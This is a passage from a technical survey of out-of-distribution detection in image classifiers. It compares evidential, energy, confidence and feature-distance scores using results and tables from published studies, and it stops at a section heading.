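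Shen and colleagues dispute two of the proofs, which take the differential entropy of a point mass to be 0 when it is minus infinity. They say that the claim about weak regularisation fails once this is corrected. But their own theorem supports a stronger version of the other criticism. For any λ above zero, the ideal strength is K + 1/λ, so the distribution keeps the same width however much data there is.

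They confirmed this on real images by training on samples of different sizes. Test accuracy rose with the sample size, while the average mutual information stayed almost constant. The estimate of ambiguity was also unreliable, because it changed with λ, which the designer chooses and which has no effect on how random the outcome is. For a fair coin, the true entropy is 0.69, but the average entropy under the ideal Dirichlet is 0.55 for λ = 1 and 0.69 for λ = 0.01.

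Jürgens and colleagues compared evidential uncertainty with a reference distribution made up of the predictions for one input from many models, each trained on a newly drawn training set of the same size. Its spread shows how much the prediction depends on the particular training set. They proved that for any data distribution there is a regularisation strength at which the evidential distribution differs from this reference. Shen and colleagues conclude from their formula that the two differ for any particular λ.

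A fixed λ can give the Dirichlet the right width for at most one sample size. For example, an estimate of a coin's bias from n tosses has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, while the ideal Dirichlet with ν = 100 has a standard deviation of 0.5/√103, or 0.049, regardless of n. The two agree at 103 tosses, but after 10,000 tosses the estimate's standard deviation has fallen to 0.005.

A further paper by Bengs and colleagues argues that practically no loss can reward the correct distribution over class probabilities if it scores predictions against labels drawn from those probabilities. Labels alone contain too little information. For example, if each coin is tossed once, a bag of fair coins will come up heads half the time on average, and so will a bag in which half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half 10% of the time. Shen and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't cover losses that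 compare two distributions directly. This reply is useful only if a meaningful target distribution is available, and in the usual evidential methods the target is artificial.

Strength can also reflect ambiguity, which it is supposed to exclude. Davies, Roig Vilamala and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, point out that Sensoy and colleagues' regulariser penalises evidence for wrong classes and so lowers the strength where classes overlap, which makes ambiguous inputs look like unfamiliar ones. They also found that the strength was closely tied to the true class. For some text classifiers, simple models given only the strength predicted the class about as accurately as the classifier itself. In methods trained with OOD samples, this link was weak or absent.

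*Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2026) reports the most extreme failure. It compares two evidential classifiers that differed only in whether the regulariser was phased in gradually enough. When it was not, accuracy fell to the level of guessing while the strength grew without limit. The network added evidence to all classes equally, so the class probabilities were uniform despite the huge strength. A large strength can therefore be an artefact of optimisation.

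These criticisms do not refute the claim that evidential scores can detect OOD inputs. Belief Matching reached an average AUROC of 94% even though its ideal strength does not depend on sample size. Shen and colleagues themselves consider evidential methods usable as efficient OOD detectors, but not as measures of uncertainty.

### Learning the strength from many models

The most direct way to make uncertainty about an input reflect how much the answer depends on the training data is to vary that data. Shen and colleagues do this with a method they call bootstrap distillation. They trained 100 ordinary classifiers, each on a random 80% of the training set, and then trained a single network to output, for each input, the Dirichlet that best fits the classifiers' 100 probability vectors. With exponentiated outputs, log S is still the negative energy of the final network, but training now ties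 it to the agreement between the classifiers instead of a fixed ν.

The mutual information of this network fell steadily as the training set grew, as the ignorance claim requires. For OOD detection, the method depends on the classifiers agreeing on ID inputs and disagreeing on OOD inputs, which Shen and colleagues state as an assumption. But classifiers trained on overlapping data could make the same mistake on an unfamiliar input, and the strength would then be high.

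Bootstrap distillation improved detection only slightly on CIFAR-10. With mutual information as the score, its average AUROC was 94.9%, compared with 94.3% for Belief Matching and 93.3% for an older method that distils models differing only in their random starting points. Shen and colleagues report a clearer advantage on CIFAR-100. Using more classifiers improved the results further but required more computation for training.

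Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki leave out evidential training altogether and calculate the parameters from an ensemble's softmax outputs. If a class has mean probability p and variance v across the ensemble, the variance formula for the Dirichlet gives

S = p(1 − p)/v − 1.

With a mean of 0.8, a standard deviation of 0.1 across the models gives a strength of 15, and a standard deviation of 0.2 gives a strength of 3. Their method matches the means and variances of all the classes. They report that it often works better than evidential training for selective classification, in which a model declines to answer when its uncertainty is high. Selective classification tests how well a model catches its mistakes on familiar classes, so this result doesn't show how well the same strength would detect OOD inputs.

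## How far real detectors agree

The earlier derivations predict that negative energy and the maximum logit rank inputs similarly on almost any classifier, while distance and confidence do so only on networks with suitable features. We can test this on trained networks by checking whether the scores are correlated, whether the detectors make the same errors, and whether they respond to the same content in an image. Researchers have studied the first two questions much more than the third.

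### Correlated scores

To choose scores for a combined detector, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, computed covariance matrices of detection scores on held-out ImageNet images, one for a ResNet-50 and one for a vision transformer. When several scores were highly correlated, they kept the one that best predicted the classifier's mistakes on ImageNet. They also dropped two scores that predicted mistakes hardly better than chance.

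This selection dropped negative energy on both networks but kept the Mahalanobis score from the last layer, so energy was redundant once other scores were available and distance wasn't. It also kept a score computed from the softmax probabilities on each network. This was the MSP on the transformer and D_α, which uses the sum of the squared probabilities, on the ResNet-50.

The correlations come only from ID images, so two scores may be unrelated there, where each mostly reflects harmless variation, and still both fall on OOD images. Guille-Escuret and colleagues also don't say how high a correlation had to be before they dropped a score. They left out one score, D_β, without relying on a correlation, because in their setting it is the MSP on a different scale and always has the same AUROC.

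Negative energy and the maximum logit came close to that. On 14 sets of test images and two networks, their AUROCs never differed by more than 1.3 points. The scores are similar because negative energy exceeds the maximum logit by −log MSP, which is almost zero when one logit is much larger than the rest. Scaling up all the logits should therefore bring the two scores closer together.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (Novello, Prudent and colleagues, 2024) reports results that fit this prediction. They computed the maximum logit and negative energy after modifying the network's activations in several ways. With SCALE, which multiplies the activations by a factor, the two scores' AUROCs differed by at most 0.04 points in six tests. With ReAct, which caps large activations, the maximum logit reached an AUROC of 79.9% on near-OOD data for ImageNet-200,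 a 200-class version of ImageNet, while negative energy reached only 72.4%. Without any modification, the gap was 0.4 points. The size of the logits is probably the reason, but this is a guess because the paper reports only AUROCs.

Their results for unmodified scores also include three distances:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
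|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.26% | 90.07% | 79.24% | 76.92% | 83.31% | 89.69% |
| Maximum logit | 87.74% | 89.70% | 80.23% | 78.68% | 82.88% | 90.64% |
| Negative energy | 87.80% | 89.75% | 80.17% | 78.75% | 82.50% | 90.37% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.75% | 92.66% | 79.73% | 82.31% | 81.29% | 90.78% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.02% | 91.12% | 59.96% | 71.79% | 64.03% | 79.45% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 85.93% | 92.28% | 79.67% | 83.59% | 82.85% | 89.97% |

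On near-OOD data for CIFAR-100, the plain Mahalanobis score is about 19 points below the MSP, but the relative version is within half a point of it. We'd expect this if subtracting the background removes much of the term that the softmax discards. On far-OOD data for CIFAR-100, however, the relative score is almost 7 points above the MSP, so it isn't just a confidence score.

### Opposite errors

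Two detectors with similar AUROCs may or may not make the same errors, but a large difference in AUROC sets a minimum on how much they disagree. If one detector's AUROC is 50 points higher, then for at least half of all ID–OOD pairs, it ranks the pair correctly and the other doesn't.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues found some very large differences between detectors because they tested more than new classes. Their benchmark, BROAD, also includes adversarial attacks, computer-generated images, corrupted images and photographs that show two ImageNet classes at once. The attacked images are ImageNet images with small pixel changes computed to mislead the same network that the detector uses. The table gives AUROCs for four of the test sets.

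| Network | Test images | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | iNaturalist | 88.34% | 91.17% | 63.18% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-O | 28.55% | 40.69% | 84.45% |
| ResNet-50 | Attacked | 30.82% | 18.54% | 88.19% |
| ResNet-50 | Two classes | 67.52% | 62.79% | 38.92% |
| Transformer | iNaturalist | 96.39% | 98.65% | 99.63% |
| Transformer | ImageNet-O | 82.31% | 90.04% | 94.28% |
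| Transformer | Attacked | 26.64% | 24.82% | 78.54% |
| Transformer | Two classes | 71.93% | 71.63% | 63.41% |

On the ResNet-50, the distance correctly ranks at least 69% of the pairs with attacked images that the maximum logit gets wrong. With two-class photographs, the MSP correctly ranks at least 28% of the pairs that the distance gets wrong. (The ImageNet-O result needs a caveat. Its creators chose images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigns to ImageNet classes, so confidence scores on that network were bound to do badly.)

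These failures resemble points B and D in the toy classifier, but only by analogy, because Guille-Escuret and colleagues didn't measure where the features lay. An attack raises the logit of a wrong class, and they remark that attacked images may have unusually long feature vectors. Such an image would be like B, which has high confidence but lies far from every class mean. A photograph of two classes may land between their means, like D, which has low confidence but lies at a moderate distance.

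We can do a similar calculation for ordinary OOD images with the FPR95 figures of Sun and colleagues. Subtracting one detector's figure from the other's shows that at least 45% of house numbers were missed only by negative energy, and at least 58% of cropped LSUN scenes were missed only by the Mahalanobis score.

Two scores that both have high AUROCs, however, must order most pairs the same way. On the transformer, the maximum logit misranks 1.35% of the iNaturalist pairs and the distance misranks 0.37%. Even if they misrank entirely different pairs, the two scores agree on the order of more than 98% of them. They agree here because the test is easy, regardless of the geometry of the features.

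### Combining detectors

If two detectors make different errors, combining them should help. Guille-Escuret and colleagues fitted a mixture of ten Gaussians to the selected scores of correctly classified ID images and used its density as a new score. The combined detector can reject an input whose scores are normal individually but unusual together, such as high confidence at a large distance.

On the transformer, the combination had an average AUROC of 84.4% over the five kinds of shift, compared with 77.6% for the best single score, the last-layer Mahalanobis distance. A version that needed less computation used only the MSP, the maximum logit, negative energy and two Mahalanobis scores, and reached 82.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining confidence and distance.

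The ResNet-50 benefited less. Guille-Escuret and colleagues report an improvement of 4.04 points over ReAct, but SHE was a better single detector in their results, at 71.9%. The combination reached 73.9%, only 2 points above SHE, and the version that needs less compute beat SHE by 0.3 points.

Novello and colleagues searched for good combinations among 28 scores and observed that some carry complementary information while others are redundant. They illustrated this with a plot of three weakly correlated scores, but they chose those three for the purpose, so the improvement from combining scores is better evidence. One way they combined scores was to estimate their joint cumulative distribution on ID images and use it as the new score. The table shows the sets of scores their search selected for this method. Gram is based on correlations between activations, and GEN is an entropy-like measure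 of the softmax probabilities.

| ID data and type of OOD | Selected set | Best single score | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | Nearest neighbour, energy | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10, far | Nearest neighbour, Gram, ViM | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-100, near | Entropy, GEN, relative Mahalanobis, ViM | 80.4% | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-100, far | Nearest neighbour, Gram, ODIN with ReAct, relative Mahalanobis | 86.6% | 90.7% |
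| ImageNet-200, near | Nearest neighbour, entropy, maximum logit with ASH, ODIN with ASH | 83.8% | 85.1% |
| ImageNet-200, far | Energy with ASH, GEN with ReAct, maximum logit with SCALE, ViM | 93.0% | 95.8% |

Every set uses both the logits and some direct measurement of the features, if we count ViM as both. However, the search used half of the images from each OOD dataset to choose a set and the other half to test it. When Novello and colleagues chose the shortlist using separate proxy outliers, the same search improved on the best single score by at most 0.1 points on the three far-OOD tests. Another search method kept most of the improvement on the CIFAR datasets but fell slightly below the best single score on ImageNet-200. The scores complement each other, but it is hard to choose the right ones without knowing what kind of OOD input to expect.

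For sets of more than two scores, the best model of the joint distribution treated the scores as independent. Novello and colleagues call this surprising, since scores computed from the same logits clearly aren't independent. The result is a reason not to read too much into correlations between scores.

### Groups of statistically tied detectors

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, examines which detectors have indistinguishable performance. They trained a VGG-13 convolutional network from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer. The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with classes merged into broader ones, and Tiny ImageNet.

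A clustering algorithm sorted the OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups, using four measures of distance in CLIP's feature space. Two of the measures compare whole datasets. The other two average how closely each image matches the nearest ID class, represented either by example images or by the class name. With the CIFAR datasets as ID data, house numbers and LSUN scenes were mid and textures were far. With Tiny ImageNet, house numbers were the only far set, and LSUN scenes were near.

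Their main measures, AURC and AUGRC, summarise how often the system accepts an input it should have rejected, across all thresholds. AUGRC uses the probability that an input is both accepted and a failure. In the OOD tests they left out ID images that the network misclassified, so every failure was an OOD input. Both measures depend only on how a score orders the inputs, so rank-equivalent scores always have the same AURC and the same AUGRC.

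Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier rank the detectors within each block, such as one training run on one dataset, and use a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differ more than expected by chance. If the ranks do differ, they compare every pair of detectors with a second test, correcting for the number of comparisons. They then use an algorithm to find the largest groups in which no two detectors differ significantly.

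The leading groups depended on the network and the kind of shift:

| Task | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding misclassified ID images | MSP, GEN | MSP, GEN and other entropy scores |
| Near OOD | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |
| Mid and far OOD | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |

CTM is the largest cosine between the feature vector and any class's weight vector. NNGuide multiplies negative energy by a measure of similarity to the nearest training features. The kernel PCA error measures how badly a curved surface fitted to the unit-length training features reconstructs a new feature vector.

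We can't conclude that detectors in the same group compute the same thing. In a worked example on CIFAR-10, which compares six detectors on misclassified ID images in 15 blocks, CTM was tied with both the MSP and fDBD, but the MSP and fDBD differed significantly. This couldn't happen if tied detectors were always rank-equivalent, because if one score is a strictly increasing function of a second, and the second of a third, then the first is also a strictly increasing function of the third.

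Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's main results can leave out a detector that is statistically tied with one of the leaders. They sort detectors into groups that don't overlap, starting with the best, and their main results show only the first group for each task. In the example above, a learned confidence score was tied with both GEN and the MSP, but GEN and the MSP differed from each other. GEN and the learned confidence score formed the first group, so the MSP went into the second, despite its tie with the learned confidence score.

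Whether a test finds a significant difference also depends on the amount of data, so more blocks could split a group. Even a near-perfect tie may be specific to one network. Guille-Escuret and colleagues found that ASH, which modifies activations before computing the energy, matched ordinary negative energy to within 0.01 points on all 14 test sets for the transformer. On the ResNet-50, the AUROC for attacked images was 57.7% with ASH and 18.5% with ordinary negative energy.

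### Why the two networks differ

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier explain the difference between VGG-13 and the transformer by how close each is to neural collapse, the state in which features gather at their class means and the means line up with the classifier's weights. Lower values in the table mean closer to collapse:

| ID data | Weight–mean mismatch, VGG-13 | Weight–mean mismatch, transformer | Within-class variation, VGG-13 | Within-class variation, transformer |
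|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| CIFAR-100, merged classes | 0.05 | 1.09 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.03 | 1.13 | 0.002 | 0.037 |

The mismatch is 2 − 2c, where c is the cosine between the weight matrix and the matrix of centred class means, each flattened into a vector. On CIFAR-10, c is 0.98 for VGG-13 and 0.37 for the transformer. The transformer's clusters are fairly tight on the CIFAR datasets, but its weights point in quite different directions from its class means.

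This property matters for the relation between distance and confidence because the earlier derivation required aligned weights, class means of equal length and equal biases, but not tight clusters. The lengths of the class means also varied more on the transformer, by 9% to 20% of their average compared with 2% to 7% on VGG-13. The maximum logit and the Euclidean distance should therefore differ mainly because of feature length on VGG-13, while on the transformer they can also differ because they treat different directions as typical of a class.

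Collapse also helps explain why CTM and fDBD appear together on VGG-13. Under full collapse, the average distance to the decision boundaries is a multiple of the maximum logit. fDBD divides this average by the distance from the overall feature mean. If that mean is at the origin and the biases are zero, the result is a multiple of the cosine, so fDBD and CTM are rank equivalent. They can differ more as a network departs from these conditions.

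The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The networks differ in architecture, pretraining and training method as well as in collapse, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of collapse. Some details also don't fit the explanation. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the success of fDBD on CIFAR-100 partly to loose clusters, but they measured clusters about as tight as on CIFAR-10. The mismatch between weights and means is clearly larger on CIFAR-100, so it explains the result better.

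They also argue that the transformer keeps a residual from pretraining that is orthogonal to the weights but still affects how peaked the softmax output is. That can't be right, because a component orthogonal to all the weights doesn't change any logit. If removing low-variance directions improves the softmax scores, at least some of those directions must affect the logits.

### Medical images

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also summarise two medical benchmarks that at first seem to disagree. In the first, OpenMIBOOD, Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets. Feature-based detectors did better than probability-based ones in most settings, and methods that work on ordinary photographs often failed. Even ViM and the residual score, which both use features, were inconsistent.

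Bungert and colleagues tested confidence scores on skin images, chest X-rays, microscope images and CT scans of lung nodules, using image corruption, changes in data source and unfamiliar forms of a disease. None of the advanced scores consistently outperformed the MSP. This doesn't contradict OpenMIBOOD, because the alternatives Bungert and colleagues tested were mostly other ways of estimating confidence, not distances between features.

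Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that feature-based scores do better on medical tasks because these tasks often have fewer classes and less varied images. Both benchmarks compare performance over whole datasets, so they show that the best family of scores depends on the data, but not that distance and confidence scores miss images from different patients.

### What the detectors respond to

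An attribution map shows how much each pixel contributes to a score, for example by using the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel. A concept-based explanation does the same for recognisable properties, such as stripes or wheels. Few studies use either method to compare distance, confidence and evidential scores directly, and none of the three studies in this section does.

If f = φ(g) and φ is differentiable, the derivative of f with respect to any pixel is φ′(g) times the derivative of g. Rank-equivalent scores should therefore have the same attribution map up to a positive factor, as long as φ′(g) isn't zero. For example, negative energy and log S are equal when the Dirichlet parameters are exponentiated logits, so their attribution maps should be identical.

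Distance and confidence can have very different maps. In the toy classifier, these are the derivatives with respect to the two features:

| Point | Maximum logit | Negative squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B = (6, 0) | (2, 0) | (−8, 0) |
| C = (2, 4) | (2, 0) | (0, −8) |

At B, any small change to the image that raises one score lowers the other. But once rescaled, a map that shows only the size of each contribution, not its sign, would look the same for both scores. Similar maps are therefore weak evidence that the scores agree unless the maps show the sign.

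The two-class photographs of Guille-Escuret and colleagues come closest to an experiment on image content. Their control set, from the same source, contains photographs that each show only one of the chosen ImageNet classes. On the ResNet-50, the AUROC of the MSP rose from 53.3% on the control set to 67.5% on the two-class set, while that of the last-layer Mahalanobis score fell from 51.0% to 38.9%. The two-class images therefore looked more out-of-distribution than the control images under the confidence score, but less so under the distance score. On the transformer, they looked more out-of-distribution under both. The sets contain different photographs, not edited copies, so other differences may contribute.

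### When distance and confidence respond alike

In the toy classifier, whose weights align with its class means, distance and confidence scores rank inputs identically if the inputs' feature vectors have the same length.

For example, the point (4.47, 0) has about the same length as C but lies in the class direction. Its maximum logit is 6.9, compared with 2 for C, and its squared distance is 6.1, compared with 16 for C. Both scores rank C below this point, whereas they disagreed when C was compared with B.

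Distance and confidence scores should therefore behave alike on a network such as VGG-13 if OOD features differ from ID features mainly in direction. The two scores can disagree if the OOD features also differ in length, or if the weights and class means are as poorly aligned as on the fine-tuned transformer. With a Mahalanobis distance, unequal variances can also change the ranking, even when the lengths are equal.

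None of the three studies tested an evidential detector, so there is no comparable evidence on whether evidential scores follow the energy or the feature density in practice.

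## What the shared structure says about why detection works

If a network's Dirichlet parameters are the exponentials of its logits, the log of the Dirichlet strength equals the negative energy. Any explanation of why energy detects OOD inputs then also explains why the evidential score does. The equation doesn't explain why either score works, because it also holds for networks whose scores fail to detect OOD inputs.

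A full explanation of why detection works must identify where in feature space the score is low and explain why the network maps OOD inputs there but not ID inputs. The derivations so far cover only the first part, which is geometric. They show, for example, that every confidence score gives the toy points A = (2, 0) and C = (2, 4) the same value, so all of them miss any OOD input that lands at C. But we can't tell from them whether a photograph of a kangaroo lands at C.

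### Two mechanisms behind softmax confidence

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) begin *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* by noting that published AUROCs for softmax confidence range from 75% to 99%, although researchers often say it can't express unfamiliarity, which would imply an AUROC of about 50%. Methods designed to do better typically add only 1 to 5 points.

Pearce and colleagues define the valid OOD region as the set of feature vectors that a detector scores as less familiar than 95% of the training data. For the confidence scores in the toy classifier, this region is the strip around the decision boundary where |x| is below about 0.43. For the distance score, it is everything outside two discs of radius 2.4 around the class means. They observe that an input in the confidence region usually lies in the distance region too, but the reverse is not usually true. Point D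 is an exception because the toy classes are so close that the two discs overlap there.

Their first mechanism, which enlarges the confidence region, is the simplex arrangement known from neural collapse, here for the weight vectors and without biases. They prove that this arrangement minimises a regularised cross-entropy loss if the classes are Gaussian and their means have a fixed length. Under further assumptions, it also maximises an approximation of the valid OOD region. In trained networks, they found small biases and weight vectors of similar length at roughly even angles, though the vectors for related classes, such as dog breeds, pointed in somewhat similar directions.

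A numerical example shows what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose three classes have the weight vectors (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The feature vector (1, 0) points along the third weight vector and has an MSP of 0.665. Rotating the feature vector to (0.9, −0.44) makes its direction less typical, lowering the largest cosine to 0.9, but raises the MSP to 0.70 because the logit of the first class falls faster than that of the third.

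To test the mechanism, Pearce and colleagues froze the last layer of a small network in various arrangements and trained the rest on three classes of handwritten digits. Accuracy was about 99.5% in every case, but only the simplex and an ordinary trainable layer had a high AUROC against Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Freezing the weights also changes which features the network learns, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the region's size.

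A large region helps detection only if OOD inputs land in it. The second mechanism is that deep networks respond mainly to the features that distinguish the training classes. A convolutional filter responds most strongly to the pattern it has learned. An unfamiliar image usually contains few of these patterns, and rarely in the usual combinations, so its feature vector tends to be shorter and to point less clearly towards any class.

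Pearce and colleagues combine the two mechanisms in a simplified formula. Write c for the largest cosine, and assume a perfect simplex of unit-length weights in which every other cosine is −1/(K − 1). Then

MSP = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−‖h‖ · (c + 1/(K − 1)))).

The exponent contains the maximum logit, ‖h‖ · c, plus ‖h‖/(K − 1), which becomes negligible with many classes. In this model, the MSP and the maximum logit therefore rank inputs almost identically, and the same explanation applies to both. The assumption about the other cosines fails when two classes tie, as with the lookalike dog breeds.

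We put Abrahao's CIFAR-10 measurements into the formula, taking 10 as the typical length of a training feature. A training image with a cosine of 0.96 has an MSP of 0.9998, and a near-OOD image with a feature length of 8.4 and a cosine of 0.72 has an MSP of 0.992. Both scores are very close to 1, but the training image still scores higher, as detection requires.

To test the filter more broadly, Pearce and colleagues trained a network on digits reduced to 9 × 9 black-or-white pixels, sampled more than 100 million random patterns and looked at those the network classified most confidently for each class. These patterns were noisy but contained recognisable parts of digits. This is good evidence that high confidence requires class features, at least among random patterns, but weaker evidence about real OOD images, which contain edges, curves and textures that noise lacks.

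### Which mechanism fails

Softmax confidence can fail because the geometry is wrong, so that OOD features lie away from the training data but in a region of high confidence, like point B. It can also fail because the filter lets OOD inputs through, so that their features land among the ID features and no score computed from the features can separate them.

Pearce and colleagues estimated the size of each problem by comparing softmax entropy with a density score, a Gaussian mixture fitted to the last-layer features. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets and used the other four as OOD data:

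| Training data | MSP | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.4% | 88.7% | 98.5% |
| House numbers | 90.7% | 90.9% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 85.7% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.6% | 80.6% | 82.5% |
| Mean | 87.7% | 88.4% | 92.6% |

They attribute the average gap of 4.2 points between entropy and density to the geometry, including the effect of ambiguous ID images, whose low confidence is justified but makes the valid OOD region smaller. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to overlapping features. Geometry accounts for most of the loss on the two simplest datasets, while overlap accounts for 17.5 points on CIFAR-100.

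The 7.4 points are an upper estimate because they include every error the density score makes. Even a perfect density can rank separable inputs badly, as a calculation below shows.

With an EfficientNet-B1 pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on five other datasets, the density score had an average AUROC of almost 100%, and softmax entropy reached 99.5%. Pre-training seems to reduce the overlap considerably. But satellite images, flowers and pets have little in common, so this was also an easier test.

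### Confidence far from the data

A theorem by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf seems to contradict the idea that unfamiliar inputs get low confidence. As Pearce and colleagues summarise it, multiplying an input by a large enough number makes a ReLU network's confidence arbitrarily high.

The reason is that such a network is piecewise linear. When we multiply an input x by a growing factor t, the set of active neurons eventually stops changing, and from then on each logit is a linear function of t. If one logit grows faster than all the others, the gap between it and the others grows without limit and the MSP approaches 1. Moving from A = (2, 0) to B = (6, 0) in the toy classifier raises the MSP in the same way.

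As at B, the maximum logit, negative energy and the strength computed from exponentiated logits keep growing if the steepest slope is positive, while a distance detector or a strength based on a normalisable density eventually classifies the input as OOD. Scores on unit-length features level off because the direction of the feature vector converges.

So the theorem rules out any general claim that confidence falls with distance from the training data. But it has little bearing on ordinary images, because their pixel values are bounded. If the values must lie between 0 and 1, we can at most double an image whose brightest pixel is 0.5. Pearce and colleagues also ask whether a brighter digit should count as OOD. They argue that two-dimensional plots mislead people here, because the most obvious way to create an outlier in a plane is to scale up a point's coordinates, and there are no features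 for a network to filter.

### Missing familiar features

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) examines the filtering mechanism in individual features. Dietterich and Guyer hypothesize that the maximum logit is low for a new kind of object mainly because familiar features are missing, not because the network detects anything new. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images from those classes had about ten activations above 1 on average, while images from the other four had about six.

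Some of those features could respond to the background. To find out which ones depend on the object, Dietterich and Guyer heavily blurred the outlined objects in a set of photographs. They called a feature a presence feature of a class if blurring lowered its activation on average, and an absence feature if blurring raised it. They measured how much each type of feature lowered the winning logit of an OOD image compared with a typical ID image of the predicted class.

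For the OOD image with the lowest maximum logit, the results were:

| Type of feature | Weight | Reduction in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Positive | 6.23 |
| Absence | Negative | 1.11 |
| Presence | Negative | 0.13 |
| Absence | Positive | 0.05 |

Across all 857 OOD images, presence features with positive weights accounted for nearly all of the variation in the score.

Part of this result was inevitable, since a logit is a weighted sum of learned features and a pattern the network never learned can't appear in that sum. But unfamiliar objects could also have lowered the logits by activating features with negative weights, and they hardly did. The sign of a weight has a clear meaning here only because each feature's weights summed to almost zero across the classes. Dietterich and Guyer attribute this to small initial weights and weight decay, which agrees with the earlier derivation.

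Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions. The first was that the maximum logit should beat the Mahalanobis score, because the Mahalanobis score gives weight to features that are irrelevant to the predicted class. It did on all five of their benchmarks, for example by 88.3% to 59.7% on CIFAR-10 and by 73.2% to 51.5% on a hard ImageNet split. But confidence-based scores do not always beat distance-based ones. Feature density beat softmax confidence in Pearce and colleagues' experiments, and the comparisons in the previous section were also mixed. One difference between the two studies is that Dietterich and Guyer held out classes from the same dataset, whereas Pearce and colleagues used unrelated datasets.

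The second prediction was that hiding a familiar object should make it look new. Blurring the known objects lowered the AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0%. The third was that training on extra classes should improve the features and therefore detection. With ten known and ten new classes from CIFAR-100, adding the other 80 classes to the training set raised the AUROC of the maximum logit from 75.7% to 88.6%. Both results fit the hypothesis, but extra classes should also help if detection fails because features overlap.

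A more distinctive consequence of the hypothesis is that the detector misses an unfamiliar object when the image also contains a familiar one, because the familiar object activates its usual features and the maximum logit is high. Dietterich and Guyer argue for this but didn't test it. They suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately.

The toy classifier shows when other scores might do better. If the familiar object alone gives A and the second object adds (0, 4), the result is C, which a distance score or a residual detects but a confidence score doesn't. If the second object activates no features, the image stays at A and every feature-based score misses the object. In practice, many networks average their features over the image, so a second object could also weaken the familiar features by taking up space, which might lower the maximum logit.

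New objects can also have too many familiar features. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for new categories so similar to the training classes that a network tends to mistake them for those classes with high confidence. Familiar features are also easy to fake. Dietterich and Guyer predicted that an attacker could easily raise the maximum logit, and Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) confirmed this in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*.

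### Features that the weights suppress

*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) proposes that when the maximum logit misses unexpected features, they are present in the feature vector but the last layer ignores them. Under this attenuation hypothesis, a class learns small weights for features that matter only to other classes. This helps classification but suppresses features that could reveal an unknown input.

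COSTARR joins the feature vector h, before the weights act on it, to the vector of products w_ki · h_i, which add up to the logit of class k apart from the bias. It then computes the cosine between the joined vector and its average for the predicted class, rescales the cosine to lie between 0 and 1, and multiplies it by a normalised maximum logit.

For one ImageNet class, Rabinowitz and colleagues compared 40 ordinary images with the unknown images that the network most confidently assigned to it. The average logits were close, at 8.96 for the ordinary images and 8.14 for the unknown ones, but the average COSTARR scores were further apart, at 0.647 and 0.369.

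They then removed parts of the score. The next table gives the AUOSCR with NINCO as the unknown images. AUOSCR is the area under a curve that plots the share of known images the system accepts and classifies correctly against the share of unknown images it accepts.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXtV2-H | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.625 | 0.735 | 0.706 |
| MSP | 0.664 | 0.754 | 0.760 |
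| Products only | 0.365 | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Features only | 0.681 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
| Both, without the logit | 0.690 | 0.775 | 0.809 |
| Full COSTARR | 0.699 | 0.782 | 0.812 |

The cosine with the average feature vector beats both confidence scores by itself on all three networks. This supports the claim that features contain useful information that the logits lose. The table gives much less support to the claim that a detector needs both vectors, because adding the products to the features gained 0.002 or nothing on the two newer networks.

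The low value for products alone on the ResNet-50 is also hard to interpret. In the versions without the logit, Rabinowitz and colleagues chose the class with the highest cosine, so classification errors lower AUOSCR even if detection is good.

The algebra suggests that information is lost when the network adds the products into a single logit, rather than when it multiplies each feature by its weight. If no weight is exactly zero, dividing each product by its weight recovers the original feature, but many different feature vectors give the same sum. A cosine between products gives features with large weights more influence than a cosine between the features themselves does.

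### The case against feature distances

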